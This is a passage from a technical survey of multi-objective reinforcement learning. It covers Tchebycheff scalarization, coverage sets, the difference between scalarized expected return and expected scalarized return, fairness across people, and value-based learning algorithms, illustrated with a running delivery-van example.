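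An owner who wants a van that is fairly quick and fairly cheap to run may well prefer C, and no adjustment of linear weights will produce it. A weighted sum lets enough of one criterion make up for any lack of another. Perny and Weng (2010), in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, therefore used the *Tchebycheff function*, which measures how far a value vector falls short of a reference point **z**:

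T(**V**) = maxᵢ λᵢ|zᵢ − Vᵢ| + δ Σ λᵢ|zᵢ − Vᵢ|

Lower values are better. The λᵢ are positive weights and δ is a tiny positive number. The first term is the largest weighted shortfall. The second term breaks ties. D and E both have a largest shortfall of 7, but D's shortfalls add up to 11 and E's to 14. D therefore ranks higher, as it should, because it dominates E.

Perny and Weng usually take the *ideal point* as the reference, which combines the best attainable value on each objective. Finding it requires solving one ordinary MDP per objective. For the van, the ideal point is (10, 10), and with equal weights the function selects C. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it selects D, whose largest weighted shortfall is 2.8, against 3.6 for C and 4 for A. The function selects only Pareto-optimal policies, and suitable weights can make it select any of them.

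Perny and Weng compared the weighted sum with the Tchebycheff function on 100 random navigation problems in which a robot crosses a grid and each move tends to favour one of two conflicting criteria. The weighted sum usually gave unbalanced results, while the Tchebycheff solutions were always balanced. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, vary the Tchebycheff function's weights to explore different trade-offs systematically.

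When the utility function is non-linear, utilities no longer add up over time. Roijers and colleagues consider two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0), a reference point of (3, 3) and equal weights of 0.5. The total reward equals the reference point, so its shortfall is zero, but if an agent applies the function to each step separately, each has a shortfall of about 1.5. The agent therefore cannot replace each reward vector with its Tchebycheff score and solve the result as an ordinary MDP.

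### When the utility function becomes known

Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios, which differ in when somebody supplies the weights.

- **Unknown weights.** A public transport authority wants short journeys and little pollution. Economists can put a price on both, but pollution credits trade on a market and their price keeps changing. If planning takes too long to repeat every day, the authority can compute a coverage set in advance and look up the best policy once it knows the day's price.
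- **Decision support.** Nobody ever writes the weights down. A new train line might spoil a view that the planners cannot value, or the members of a committee might disagree about it. The algorithm produces a menu of policies and people choose from it.
- **Known weights.** The utility function is settled before planning starts, so one policy is enough.

The planners could try to put a price on the view, for instance by measuring how far house prices fall when a view disappears. But Roijers and colleagues argue that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which is often harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The effects of weights can also be hard to foresee. If the van's owner uses a weighted sum, raising the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the van from plan B to plan A, but raising it further to 0.99 doesn't change the plan.

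Hayes and colleagues added three scenarios in which the user's preferences emerge or change over time. In *interactive decision support*, the agent learns about the user and the environment at the same time. A traveller who cannot put a number on comfort might rank a few proposed journeys, and the agent uses the rankings to find a single suitable policy. In the *dynamic utility function* scenario, preferences change over time, as when a new government takes over a fifteen-year programme of military purchases. An agent that already has a coverage set can switch policies without performing poorly while it relearns. In *review and adjust*, the user selects a policy but can reconsider before it runs, or revise the list of objectives.

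### Six kinds of problem and their solutions

Roijers and colleagues base their taxonomy on whether the user needs one policy or many, whether utility is linear or merely increasing, and whether policies may be stochastic.

| | One policy | Many policies |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear utility, with or without stochastic policies** | One deterministic stationary policy | A CCS of deterministic stationary policies |
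| **Increasing utility, deterministic policies only** | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones |
| **Increasing utility, stochastic policies allowed** | A mixture of deterministic stationary policies | A CCS of deterministic stationary policies, from which the user can make mixtures |

(The original table has eight positions, but under linear utility the answers with and without stochastic policies coincide.)

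**Linear utility.** A weighted sum of returns equals the return of the weighted sums:

**w** · (**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …) = **w** · **r**₁ + γ(**w** · **r**₂) + …

An agent that knows the weights can therefore turn each reward vector into a number and solve an ordinary MDP. A deterministic stationary policy is enough for this, and policies that use memory or randomness can do no better. If the weights are unknown, the same argument applies to each possible set of weights. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a finite CCS exists even though there are infinitely many possible sets of weights.

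**Increasing utility without randomness.** When policies must be deterministic, one that changes over time can beat every stationary one. Roijers and colleagues show this with a one-state example adapted from White's 1982 paper. The same is true in the van example if the days form one endless run with γ = 0.9. Using plan C every day has the value vector (40, 40). Alternating plans A and B daily, starting with A, is worth about (52.6, 47.4), which dominates plan C's vector. To alternate, the dispatcher has to know which day it is.

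An agent can also do better if its policy takes past rewards into account. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, utility is the lower of two reward totals, and an agent must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), then (4, 4) is better, because it brings the totals to (7, 7) instead of (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), then (0, 5) is better, because it brings them to (5, 5) instead of (9, 4).

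When the user needs many policies, the modeller cannot trim the Pareto coverage set any further without learning more about the user, because every policy on the front is the best choice under some increasing utility function, such as a Tchebycheff function with suitable weights.

**Increasing utility with randomness.** If the dispatcher may choose between plans at random, C and D are no longer worth keeping. As before, a fair coin between A and B dominates C. Choosing A with probability 0.65 and B otherwise averages (6.5, 3.5), which dominates D. If the owner judges the van by its average over many days rather than day by day, the fair coin is now best under the Tchebycheff function with equal weights, with a shortfall of 5 on each entry.

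The same is true in every finite, discounted MOMDP. Joining neighbouring value vectors of a CCS by lines or flat faces forms a surface. A *mixture policy*, which picks one of the deterministic policies at random and then follows it, can reach any point on this surface. If a policy lay above the surface, it would beat everything in the CCS for some set of linear weights. This is impossible because the CCS already contains a best policy for those weights. Mixing policies from the CCS can therefore produce the whole Pareto front.

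Although Pareto optimality is the most common solution concept in the field, Roijers and colleagues conclude that a Pareto coverage set is necessary in only one of these cases, when the user needs many policies, utility may be non-linear and policies must be deterministic. They had not found this conclusion stated elsewhere.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the value vectors of stationary stochastic policies, which draw an action afresh at each step, form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy of this kind is therefore best for some linear weights. Researchers had long believed that the set was irregular and that linear weights could explore only part of it. The result has limited practical use, because almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy at a corner of the set. For the van, the fair coin is optimal only when the weights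 are exactly equal, and then A, B and every coin between them score 5, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum could return any of them. To address this, Lu and colleagues add a term to the reward that favours spreading probability over several actions.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, worked out more of the geometry for problems in which any state may be the starting state. The value vectors fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the value vectors of deterministic policies. In almost all problems, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in their action in a single state. An algorithm can therefore solve one ordinary MDP to find a first corner on the front, then change one action at a time to find the neighbours and the faces between them. With two objectives, joining adjacent corners by straight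 lines gives the whole front, but with three, a list of corners does not show directly which faces belong to it.

A user may have good reason to reject randomness. Roijers and colleagues point out that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. Hayes and colleagues rule out any reservoir policy that has some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, however good its average outcome. In such cases the modeller cannot use the smaller set and may need the full Pareto front.

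### Fronts too large to list

The Pareto front of deterministic policies can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose an agent makes a series of decisions, each giving a prize to one of two objectives, and the prizes are 1, 2, 4 and so on. With three decisions, there are eight possible totals: (0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5) and so on up to (7, 0). None dominates another, because each pair adds up to 7. Each further decision doubles the number of totals. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) uses such a chain to show that N decisions can give 2ᴺ Pareto-optimal value vectors, which is more than a million for 20 decisions.

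If the user accepts randomness, this particular explosion disappears. All the vectors lie on one straight line, so the two policies at its ends form a CCS, and mixing them reaches every point in between. If the user insists on deterministic policies, the modeller can settle for an approximation. A set C is an *ε-cover* of the Pareto front if, for every value vector **v** on the front, C contains a vector **v**′ with

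(1 + ε)v′ᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i.

For every policy on the front, an ε-cover with ε = 0.1 contains a policy whose values, when raised by 10%, are at least as high on every objective. For the van, {A, B, D} is an ε-cover with ε = 1/3, because raising D's (6, 3) by a third gives (8, 4), which is at least as good as C's (4, 4) on both objectives.

Covers stay small because the tolerance is proportional. If we draw grid lines on each axis at 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, each 10% above the last, two vectors in the same cell differ by at most 10% on each entry, so either can replace the other. Values up to 2²⁰ need 146 intervals per axis. With two objectives, one vector per column is enough, because a vector from the highest occupied cell covers those in the cells below it. Perny and colleagues conclude that 146 vectors can replace the million.

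Even this number can be far above the minimum. For two objectives, Perny and colleagues also used a greedy method. It starts from the best value on one objective and gives up as much of it as the tolerance allows to gain on the other. It keeps the resulting policy and continues from the first Pareto-optimal vector that this policy does not cover. In a longer chain with more than half a billion Pareto-optimal vectors, the grid left 194 vectors at a tolerance of 10%, and the greedy method left 8.

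The guarantee applies to the values but not to the owner's utility. If an owner loses a contract whenever the speed score falls below 6, replacing a policy that scores 6 with one that scores 5.5 loses the contract, even though 5.5 is within the 10% tolerance. The grid also becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. With n objectives, the bound on the size of the cover is 146ⁿ⁻¹, which is 21,316 for three objectives.

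### When the entries are people

If the two objectives are the welfare of two villages rather than two criteria, all these sets contain the same policies, but no single person can settle the choice for both villages. Roijers and colleagues include committees and legislatures among the users of decision support, but a group may have no utility function. Suppose three councillors rank the plans A, D, C; D, C, A; and C, A, D. By two votes to one, they prefer A to D, D to C and C to A. No function that assigns one number to each plan can reproduce those preferences, so the premise of the utility-based approach fails for the council as a whole. The Pareto front is still useful to the councillors, since each would agree to drop plan E.

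A controller that runs without human input, such as a traffic light, has to apply one policy. Weng notes that Pareto optimality includes no notion of fairness to guide the choice of that policy. Plan A, for example, is Pareto-optimal although the second village gets nothing. In the taxonomy's terms, the designers need a single policy and have to fix the utility function in advance. No single person's preferences can supply that function, so it is a welfare function. Weng argues that a weighted sum is a poor candidate because it gives little control over the trade-offs.

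The CCS, {A, B}, contains an optimal plan for any owner with linear utility, but for the villages it consists of the two most unequal plans. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that fair policies stay within the CCS for welfare functions that are concave and piecewise linear, such as the service of the worse-off village. The result depends on the value vectors forming a convex set, as they do when policies may be stochastic. If the dispatcher must name one plan, C maximizes the worse-off village's service, and C is not in {A, B}. If the dispatcher may toss a coin, the best choice is a fair toss between A and B, which has value (5, 5) and is also optimal for equal linear weights.

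How often the dispatcher tosses the coin also matters to the villages. A coin tossed every morning gives each village good service on about half the days. A mixture policy that draws plan A or plan B once and keeps it permanently has equal expected values for the two villages, but one of them never gets any service. A similar loss can go unnoticed with an ε-cover. Dropping plan C because D is close enough gives the owner one fewer plan to consider, but the second village loses a quarter of its service.

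One can adapt the idea of a coverage set by replacing the family of utility functions with a family of welfare functions. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* does this for a family that runs from the average of everyone's returns to the return of the worst-off person. It constructs a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that contains, for each function in the family, one that achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible welfare. The bound on the portfolio's size depends on α and on the ratio between the largest and smallest rewards, but not on the number of people. In a public health problem where a programme with a limited budget decides whom to contact, a portfolio with α = 0.60 needed three policies. Staff could compare how each policy affected people of different ages and levels of education, then choose one on those people's behalf.

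## Applying the function before or after averaging

Choosing between plans A and B with a fair coin flip gives each village an expected five points of service, but each day one of them gets nothing. The coin flip looks ideal if the dispatcher averages the service first and then judges the result, but terrible if the dispatcher judges each day first and then averages the judgements.

Let **R** be the return of one run, and let u be a scalarization function, such as a utility or welfare function. The *scalarized expected return* (SER) of a policy π applies u to the average:

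SER(π) = u(E[**R** | π])

The *expected scalarized return* (ESR) averages the values of u:

ESR(π) = E[u(**R**) | π]

SER and ESR are equal if u is a weighted sum, because **w** · E[**R**] = E[**w** · **R**]. They are also equal for any u if the return never varies. Otherwise they can disagree. Let u be the lower of the two entries in the van's return for one day. The coin's average return is (5, 5), so its SER is 5. Whichever way the coin lands, the lower entry is 0, so its ESR is 0. Plan C always returns (4, 4) and scores 4 under both. The coin is better than plan C under SER and worse under ESR.

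When u is concave, as most functions that favour balance are, Jensen's inequality implies that ESR is never higher than SER. A policy can still have a high SER and a low ESR, as the coin's score of 0 shows. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small problem in which u is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. Under a weighted sum, the best choice is one of two lopsided actions. Under SER, it is an equal mixture of the two, which scores log 25 under SER but only log 9 under ESR. Under ESR, it is a third, balanced action, which scores log 16 under both criteria but is not optimal under any weighted sum.

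Randomising can therefore raise a policy's SER, but it cannot raise the best attainable ESR, because the ESR of a coin toss between policies is the average of their ESRs.

### One person: many runs or a single run

For a single decision-maker, the choice depends on when the utility arises. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose flexible employer lets early arrivals make up for late ones. The commuter follows the same policy every day and cares about the average, so SER fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has its own consequences and ESR fits. ESR also suits a patient who will have a treatment only once, because other patients' good outcomes cannot make up for a bad one.

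The choice depends on whether a good run can compensate for a bad one. Having many runs doesn't settle it alone, since both commuters travel every day.

### Several people: fair prospects or fair outcomes

When the entries are the welfare of different people, SER measures fairness *ex ante*, based on what each person can expect before any chance events occur, while ESR measures it *ex post*, based on what each person actually gets.

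Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) chose ESR in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, which is much like the van's, one policy gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They wanted to avoid treating a policy as fair when it is unfair in every run and balanced only on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness, because the welfare function is non-linear, and that one must maximise the welfare of the expected returns.

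Non-linearity explains why the two criteria differ, but it gives no reason to prefer either. Each ignores something that people may care about. When the function takes the lower entry, SER gives the coin the same score as an imaginary plan that delivers exactly five points to both villages every day. ESR gives the coin the same score as plan A, namely 0, although the coin gives the second village a chance that plan A denies it. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to John Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities. If two people need one indivisible thing, this form of ESR gives a fair lottery the same score as favouritism. For a service that a planner could divide, Fan and colleagues have the better case.

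ESR does not guarantee that every outcome is fair either. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place a shared facility, compares the largest expected cost to any person with the expected largest cost, and points out that the second measure is still an average. A van plan that returned (8, 8) with probability 0.6 and (10, 0) otherwise would score 4.8 under ESR and beat plan C, even though one village would get nothing on two days in five. Researchers in fair division sometimes require both kinds of fairness, with exact guarantees about prospects and weaker ones that hold in every outcome.

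Fair outcomes are also harder to plan for than fair prospects. *Fair Prophets* (2026) studies allocation when people's values for a resource become known one at a time and each decision is final. If only prospects have to be fair, an unbalanced run is acceptable as long as other runs offset it. If outcomes have to be fair, the planner has to balance each run as it unfolds, and the right decision also depends on how much of the budget remains.

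### Time as a third aggregation

Hall and colleagues add time to the problem. A planner has to combine rewards across people, across chance events and across time steps. The sum over time and the expectation over chance can swap places, but a non-linear function across people cannot swap with either. This leaves four different criteria. Hall and colleagues name them with the letters S (sum), C (social cost function) and E (expectation), starting with the operation that comes last. They work with costs, but the same orders apply to rewards:

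| Order | Score | What the function judges |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | Σₜ u(E[**r**ₜ]) | Each day's prospects |
| SEC | Σₜ E[u(**r**ₜ)] | Each day's outcome |
| CES | u(E[Σₜ **r**ₜ]) | Prospects over the whole period |
| ECS | E[u(Σₜ **r**ₜ)] | The outcome over the whole period |

CES is the same as SER, and ECS is the same as ESR. The table below scores four ways of running the van for two days, without discounting and with u as the lower of the two entries. The setup follows an example from Hall and colleagues in which a controller twice assigns a task to one of two agents or splits it between them.

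| Policy | SCE | SEC | CES | ECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C on both days | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plan A, then plan B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A new coin toss between A and B each day | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| One coin toss to decide which of A and B comes first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Using A and then B gives each village ten points in total, but it scores 0 under the two criteria that evaluate each day separately, because under them a gain the next day doesn't offset a loss. Flipping a coin each day scores 5 under ECS because half the time the coin lands the same way twice, leaving one village with 20 points and the other with none. Plan C ranks first only under SEC.

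Compensation over time makes sense for parcels, which can wait a day, but less so for meals. Hall and colleagues add that judging each step separately may be easier to explain to someone whose lights are out while their neighbour's are on.

*It's a matter of timescale* argues that a single problem may need several of these criteria at once. Its example is a company whose three employees share three tasks involving a toxic substance. A large dose in one day is harmful, and so is a moderate dose that builds up over months. In a simulation of 30-day schedules, an agent trained on SEC mostly left people on the tasks that matched their skills. An agent trained on ECS rotated them and held everyone's monthly dose near the limit, but some daily doses were too high. An agent trained on CES protected the two more skilled employees and exposed the third. Training on a combination of all three criteria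 exposed the third employee even more.

The order of averaging was only one cause of these differences. Each agent also used a different learning algorithm. In addition, the utility function summed the employees' scores, and each score levelled off once a dose was far above the limit, so sacrificing one employee lowered the total only slightly.

### Spare buses in a simulated week

Hall and colleagues compared the four orders more directly in a simulation of public transport. An operator has 13 buses. Six normally serve a city, three normally serve a suburb, and the operator allocates the four spares each day. Demand in the suburb is constant, while demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. After each day in service, a bus has a 2% chance of needing maintenance and missing the next day if it ran in the city, or a 1% chance if it ran in the suburb.

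A zone's daily reward is the total waiting time that the extra buses save its travellers. Each bus takes 60 minutes to complete its route, so the average wait is 30 minutes divided by the number of buses. One extra bus cuts the average wait from 5 to about 4.3 minutes in the city and from 10 to 7.5 minutes in the suburb, but more people benefit in the city. The researchers computed the best seven-day policy for each order and ran 1,000 simulations. They used two functions, the sum of the zones' rewards and the lower of the two rewards.

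With the sum, all four orders gave the same result, as they must for a linear function, and the city got more of the spare buses. With the lower reward, the gap between the zones narrowed under every order, but in different ways:

- **SEC** equalised the benefits every day, so it sent more buses to the suburb when city demand was high, to match what the city's travellers gained. Over the whole week, the other criteria did better for both zones.
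- **SCE and CES** favoured the city on high-demand days and compensated the suburb on moderate ones, relying on the probabilities of each. They nearly equalised the zones' expected totals and came close to equality in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days had high demand. If demand was high all week, the moderate days never came and a large inequality remained.
- **ECS** kept track of what each zone had already received and compensated for it as the week went on. It left much less inequality at the end of both kinds of week.

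The policies chosen under SCE and CES were fair given the probabilities, but they could not adjust when demand stayed high all week.

### Computing a policy under SER

The Bellman equation fails under SER, because the worth of an extra point for the second village depends on whether that village is behind on average, which depends on the whole policy. A different method works instead. The *occupancy measure* σₜ(s, a) is the probability that the system is in state s at step t and the agent takes action a. The expected total reward is linear in these probabilities:

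E[Σₜ **r**ₜ] = Σₜ Σₛ,ₐ σₜ(s, a) **r**(s, a)

The planner can therefore choose the probabilities directly, maximising u of this vector. The probabilities must be non-negative, match the starting distribution at the first step and obey the transition function, so that the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of being there at the next step:

Σₐ σₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ σₜ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a)

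The policy's probability of choosing a in state s at step t is then σₜ(s, a) divided by the total probability of being in s at that step. If u is concave, finding the best σ is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. If u returns the lowest entry, the problem is a linear program.

For one day of the van, the occupancy measure is just the probability of each plan. Writing these probabilities as a to e, the linear program is to make m as large as possible subject to

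10a + 4c + 6d + 3e ≥ m and 10b + 4c + 3d + 3e ≥ m, with a + b + c + d + e = 1.

The solution is a = b = ½ and m = 5, which is the fair coin. SCE and SEC also depend only on the occupancy measure. Hall and colleagues point out that policies based only on the current state and time step can produce every possible occupancy measure, so an agent that may randomise needs no other memory under these three criteria.

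When an agent learns from sample runs, applying a curved function to noisy averages biases the estimates that guide learning. For example, one toss of the coin might return (10, 0), whose lower entry is 0, although the SER is 5. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this bias had raised the number of samples needed for an error of ε well above the roughly 1/ε² of ordinary reinforcement learning, and presents an estimator that restores the usual rate.

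### Why ESR needs a memory

The occupancy measure does not determine ESR. In the two-day table, tossing a coin each day and tossing once to decide the order both use each plan with probability ½ on each day. Their occupancy measures are identical, but their ESRs are 5 and 10 respectively, because only the daily tosses can pick the same plan on both days.

The Bellman equation fails too. If **R**⁻ is the reward so far and **R**⁺ the reward to come, then in general

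max E[u(**R**⁻ + **R**⁺)] ≠ u(**R**⁻) + max E[u(**R**⁺)]

where each maximum is over policies for the remaining steps. As in the earlier choice between (4, 4) and (0, 5), the best next reward depends on the totals so far. On the second morning, plan C has the best score when judged alone, but after plan A it brings the totals to (14, 4), with a score of 4, while plan B brings them to (10, 10), with a score of 10. The van's state is the same every morning, so it does not tell the dispatcher which plan to use.

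The remedy is to add the accumulated reward to the state. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that the optimal value then obeys a recursion much like Bellman's. Without discounting, and with **x** as the reward so far and t as the number of steps left, it is

V(s, **x**, t) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, **x** + **r**(s, a), t − 1)

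starting from V(s, **x**, 0) = u(**x**). For the van, the calculation begins with the second morning. If the totals are (10, 0), the best plan is B and the final score is 10. If they are (0, 10), plan A also gives 10. From (4, 4) the best final score is 8, and from (6, 3) or (3, 3) it is 7. The dispatcher should therefore start with plan A or plan B and use the other one the next day.

Kim, Suh and colleagues turn this into an ordinary reward signal. At each step, the agent receives the increase in u that its action causes, u(**x** + **r**) − u(**x**). For plan A followed by plan B, the increases are 0 and 10. They add up to the final score, so standard algorithms for a single reward can maximise it. The researchers also combine the two criteria by applying one function to each run's return and another to the resulting averages. On the multiuser reading, the inner function could express each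 person's attitude to risk, and the outer function could express how to share good prospects.

### The price of remembering

The extended state space grows quickly. The van's single state becomes five after one day and fifteen after two, one for each possible pair of totals. In general the totals can take a continuous range of values, and then no table can list them all.

Fan and colleagues proved that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. In their problem, an agent allocates indivisible items among users, one item at each step. Finding the allocation with the highest *Nash welfare*, here the geometric mean of the users' returns, is *APX-hard*, which means that unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best result in every case. The environment in the proof is deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from chance. Under SER, an efficient algorithm exists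 for the same welfare function, because a policy can give two users equal chances of an item, which counts as half an item for each.

Peng and colleagues found a case in which good approximations are possible. Their algorithm rounds each accumulated reward down to a multiple of a step size α, then solves the recursion on the resulting grid. With |S| states, |A| actions, T time steps and d objectives, the running time is proportional to

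|S|² |A| (T/α)ᵈ

If the welfare function is smooth, a small enough α guarantees a policy whose ESR is within any chosen margin of the best. For a fixed number of objectives, d, the running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, but it grows exponentially with d. Over 100 steps with α = 1, the exponential factor is 10,000 for two objectives and ten billion for five. The polynomial bound is consistent with the hardness result, which allows the number of users to grow with the problem.

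The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, using a grid too coarse for the guarantee to apply. With five queues, it reached a Nash welfare of 2.31, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative. But with two queues, when the function was the return of the worse-served queue, it scored 3.00, while a simple method that gave each queue an equal block of time scored 4.07.

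Remembering every past allocation may also be undesirable. Hall and colleagues suggest that an allocation from ten years ago should perhaps not affect today's decisions. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older allocations progressively less weight.

### Which policies to keep under ESR

The Pareto front and the other solution sets described so far compare expected returns, so they suit SER but can leave out the best policy under ESR. In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient who wants a balance between effectiveness and comfort and whose utility is the product of the two. Treatment A results in (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and treatment B always results in (0.45, 0.45). The average for A is (0.5, 0.5), so A Pareto-dominates B. But A's expected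 utility is 0 and B's is 0.2025, so a patient who will be treated only once should choose B.

In 2021, Hayes and colleagues noted that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, filled the gap the same year by comparing whole distributions of returns instead of their averages. They used *first-order stochastic dominance*. The return **X** of one policy dominates the return **Y** of another in this sense if

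P(**X** ≤ **v**) ≤ P(**Y** ≤ **v**) for every vector **v**,

where ≤ between vectors means "no higher in any entry". Whatever threshold one picks, **X** is no more likely than **Y** to fall at or below it on all objectives together.

Röpke and colleagues objected that the resulting set rests on an implicit assumption that the objectives are statistically independent. They defined the *distributional undominated set*, in which one policy dominates another only if it also has a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. This set contains the whole Pareto front. For two objectives, they proved that it also contains the best policies for *multivariate risk-averse* decision-makers, for whom an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when the other is high than when it is low. A smaller, convex version excludes policies dominated by a random mixture of others.

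The condition on risk matters for fairness because many functions that reward balance violate it. Under the patient's product, comfort is worth more when the treatment works. If the function takes the lower of two entries, more service for one village helps only if the other is at least as well served. Suppose policy X returns (11, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and policy Y returns (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability. X dominates Y in the sense of Röpke and colleagues, so their set excludes Y if X is available. But when the function takes the lower entry, Y has an ESR of 5 and X an ESR of 0. A planner who wants the villages to share good and bad luck should not prune policies this way.

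The sets can also be too large to choose from. On randomly generated problems with 15 states, four actions and seven steps, the learned distributional undominated set contained 639 policies on average. About half of them were also in the convex version, and just over 3% were on the Pareto front. Learning the set took 17 hours on average, compared with less than a minute and a half for problems with five states, two actions and three steps.

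### Rewards after deployment

An agent with a single reward needs to observe that reward only while it learns, because a fixed policy can then choose actions from the state alone. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy depends on accumulated reward still needs reward information after deployment. The dispatcher who alternates between plans to compensate the villages, for example, has to keep measuring, or at least inferring, the service each village gets.

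In a video game, the rewards remain available after training, but a robot may have trained in a laboratory where its rewards were measured with motion capture and thermal cameras that its workplace lacks. Missing rewards don't matter if the state already reveals the accumulated reward, or if all rewards arrive at the end.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards, but an agent can't simply substitute these predictions for the real rewards. In their example, the utility is the lower of two totals. A risky first action yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent can then choose a second reward of either (4, 0) or (0, 4). If it sees the first reward, it can always balance the totals at (4, 4), for an ESR of 4. A reward model trained on the average predicts (2, 2) every time, so an agent relying on it can't tell which total is lower. It chooses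 wrongly half the time, and its ESR falls to 2. A safe first action leads to (3, 3) with certainty, so an agent that won't see its rewards should take that instead. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that designers who expect this situation also use the reward model during training, so the agent learns to prefer the safe action.

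## Algorithms that learn from vector rewards

Algorithms that learn from vector rewards produce one policy for a known utility function, a set of policies, or a single policy that adjusts to whatever weights the owner supplies. Most treat the objectives as one owner's criteria and assume that utility is linear.

### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard small test problem is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and four co-authors introduced in 2011. A submarine moves across a grid in search of one of ten treasures. The first objective is the value of the treasure, and the second is time, with a reward of −1 for every step. Treasures farther away are worth more, so the shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal.

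Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used a version with a discount factor of 0.9. The nearest treasure is one step away and has the value vector (1, −1). A treasure three steps away has (1.62, −2.71), and the farthest, at 19 steps, has (18.61, −8.64). If w is the weight on treasure, the three weighted sums are

2w − 1, 4.33w − 2.71 and 27.25w − 8.64.

The three-step treasure beats the nearest one only if w is above about 0.73, and it beats the farthest one only if w is below about 0.26. No w meets both conditions, so the three-step treasure is never the best choice under linear weights. Neither is any other treasure between the nearest and the farthest. In the DST-Mixed variant, four of the ten policies are each the best choice for some linear weights.

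### Learning one policy at a time

Ordinary Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The multiobjective version stores a vector instead. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form of the algorithm. Leaving out a refinement that speeds up learning, each step works as follows:

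1. For every action, the agent adds the discounted rewards received so far, **P**, to the discounted estimate of what is to come, and applies the utility function: u(**P** + γᵗ**Q**(s, a)).
2. It usually takes the action with the highest score, but sometimes tries another one to explore.
3. It observes the reward vector **r** and the next state s′, and finds the action a* that scores highest there.
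4. It moves its old estimate a little towards the new evidence, by a fraction α called the *learning rate*:

**Q**(s, a) ← **Q**(s, a) + α[**r** + γ**Q**(s′, a*) − **Q**(s, a)]

Suppose the submarine's estimate for an action is (10, −4), the step yields (0, −1), and the estimate for a* is (20, −5). With γ = 0.9, the new evidence is (0, −1) + 0.9 × (20, −5) = (18, −5.5). With α = 0.1, the estimate moves to (10.8, −4.15).

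If u is linear, **P** adds the same amount to every action's score, so the agent can ignore it. If u is nonlinear, the agent's state must include **P**, as it must for any policy that depends on accumulated reward. Vamplew and colleagues add that the state must also include the time step, because the agent may reach the same state with the same **P** at different times, when future rewards are discounted differently.

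This algorithm learns one policy for one utility function. The simplest way to get a set of policies is an *outer loop*, which runs the algorithm once for each of many weights. Shah and Jeewa ran an outer loop on Deep Sea Treasure with 11 settings, raising the weight on treasure from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. With linear utility, the 11 settings produced two policies, one that goes to the nearest treasure and one that goes to the farthest. An outer loop with linear weights can find at most the convex coverage set, and it may spend most of its time relearning policies it has already found.

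Shah and Jeewa also ran the loop with the Tchebycheff function, which in principle can make any Pareto-optimal policy the best one. The agent found other policies during training but lost them, and ended with three of the ten. Part of the shortfall may come from how they applied the function, since their formula scores the estimates of future reward and omits the reward already received.

In Four-Room, a larger problem in which an agent collects objects of three kinds, the linear function's policies scored higher overall than the Tchebycheff function's. The loop needed 64 settings, neither function found more than 14 policies, and the two sets of policies were entirely different.

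### Storing sets of vectors

Pareto Q-learning, which Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé introduced in 2014, needs no weights. For each state and action, the agent stores the average immediate reward and, separately, a set of undominated vectors of possible future returns. To update the set, it pools the vectors of all actions in the next state and deletes the dominated ones. To get the vectors for the current action, it multiplies each remaining vector by γ and adds the average immediate reward. This is a learned version of White's equation for sets, and both are safest where transitions are deterministic.

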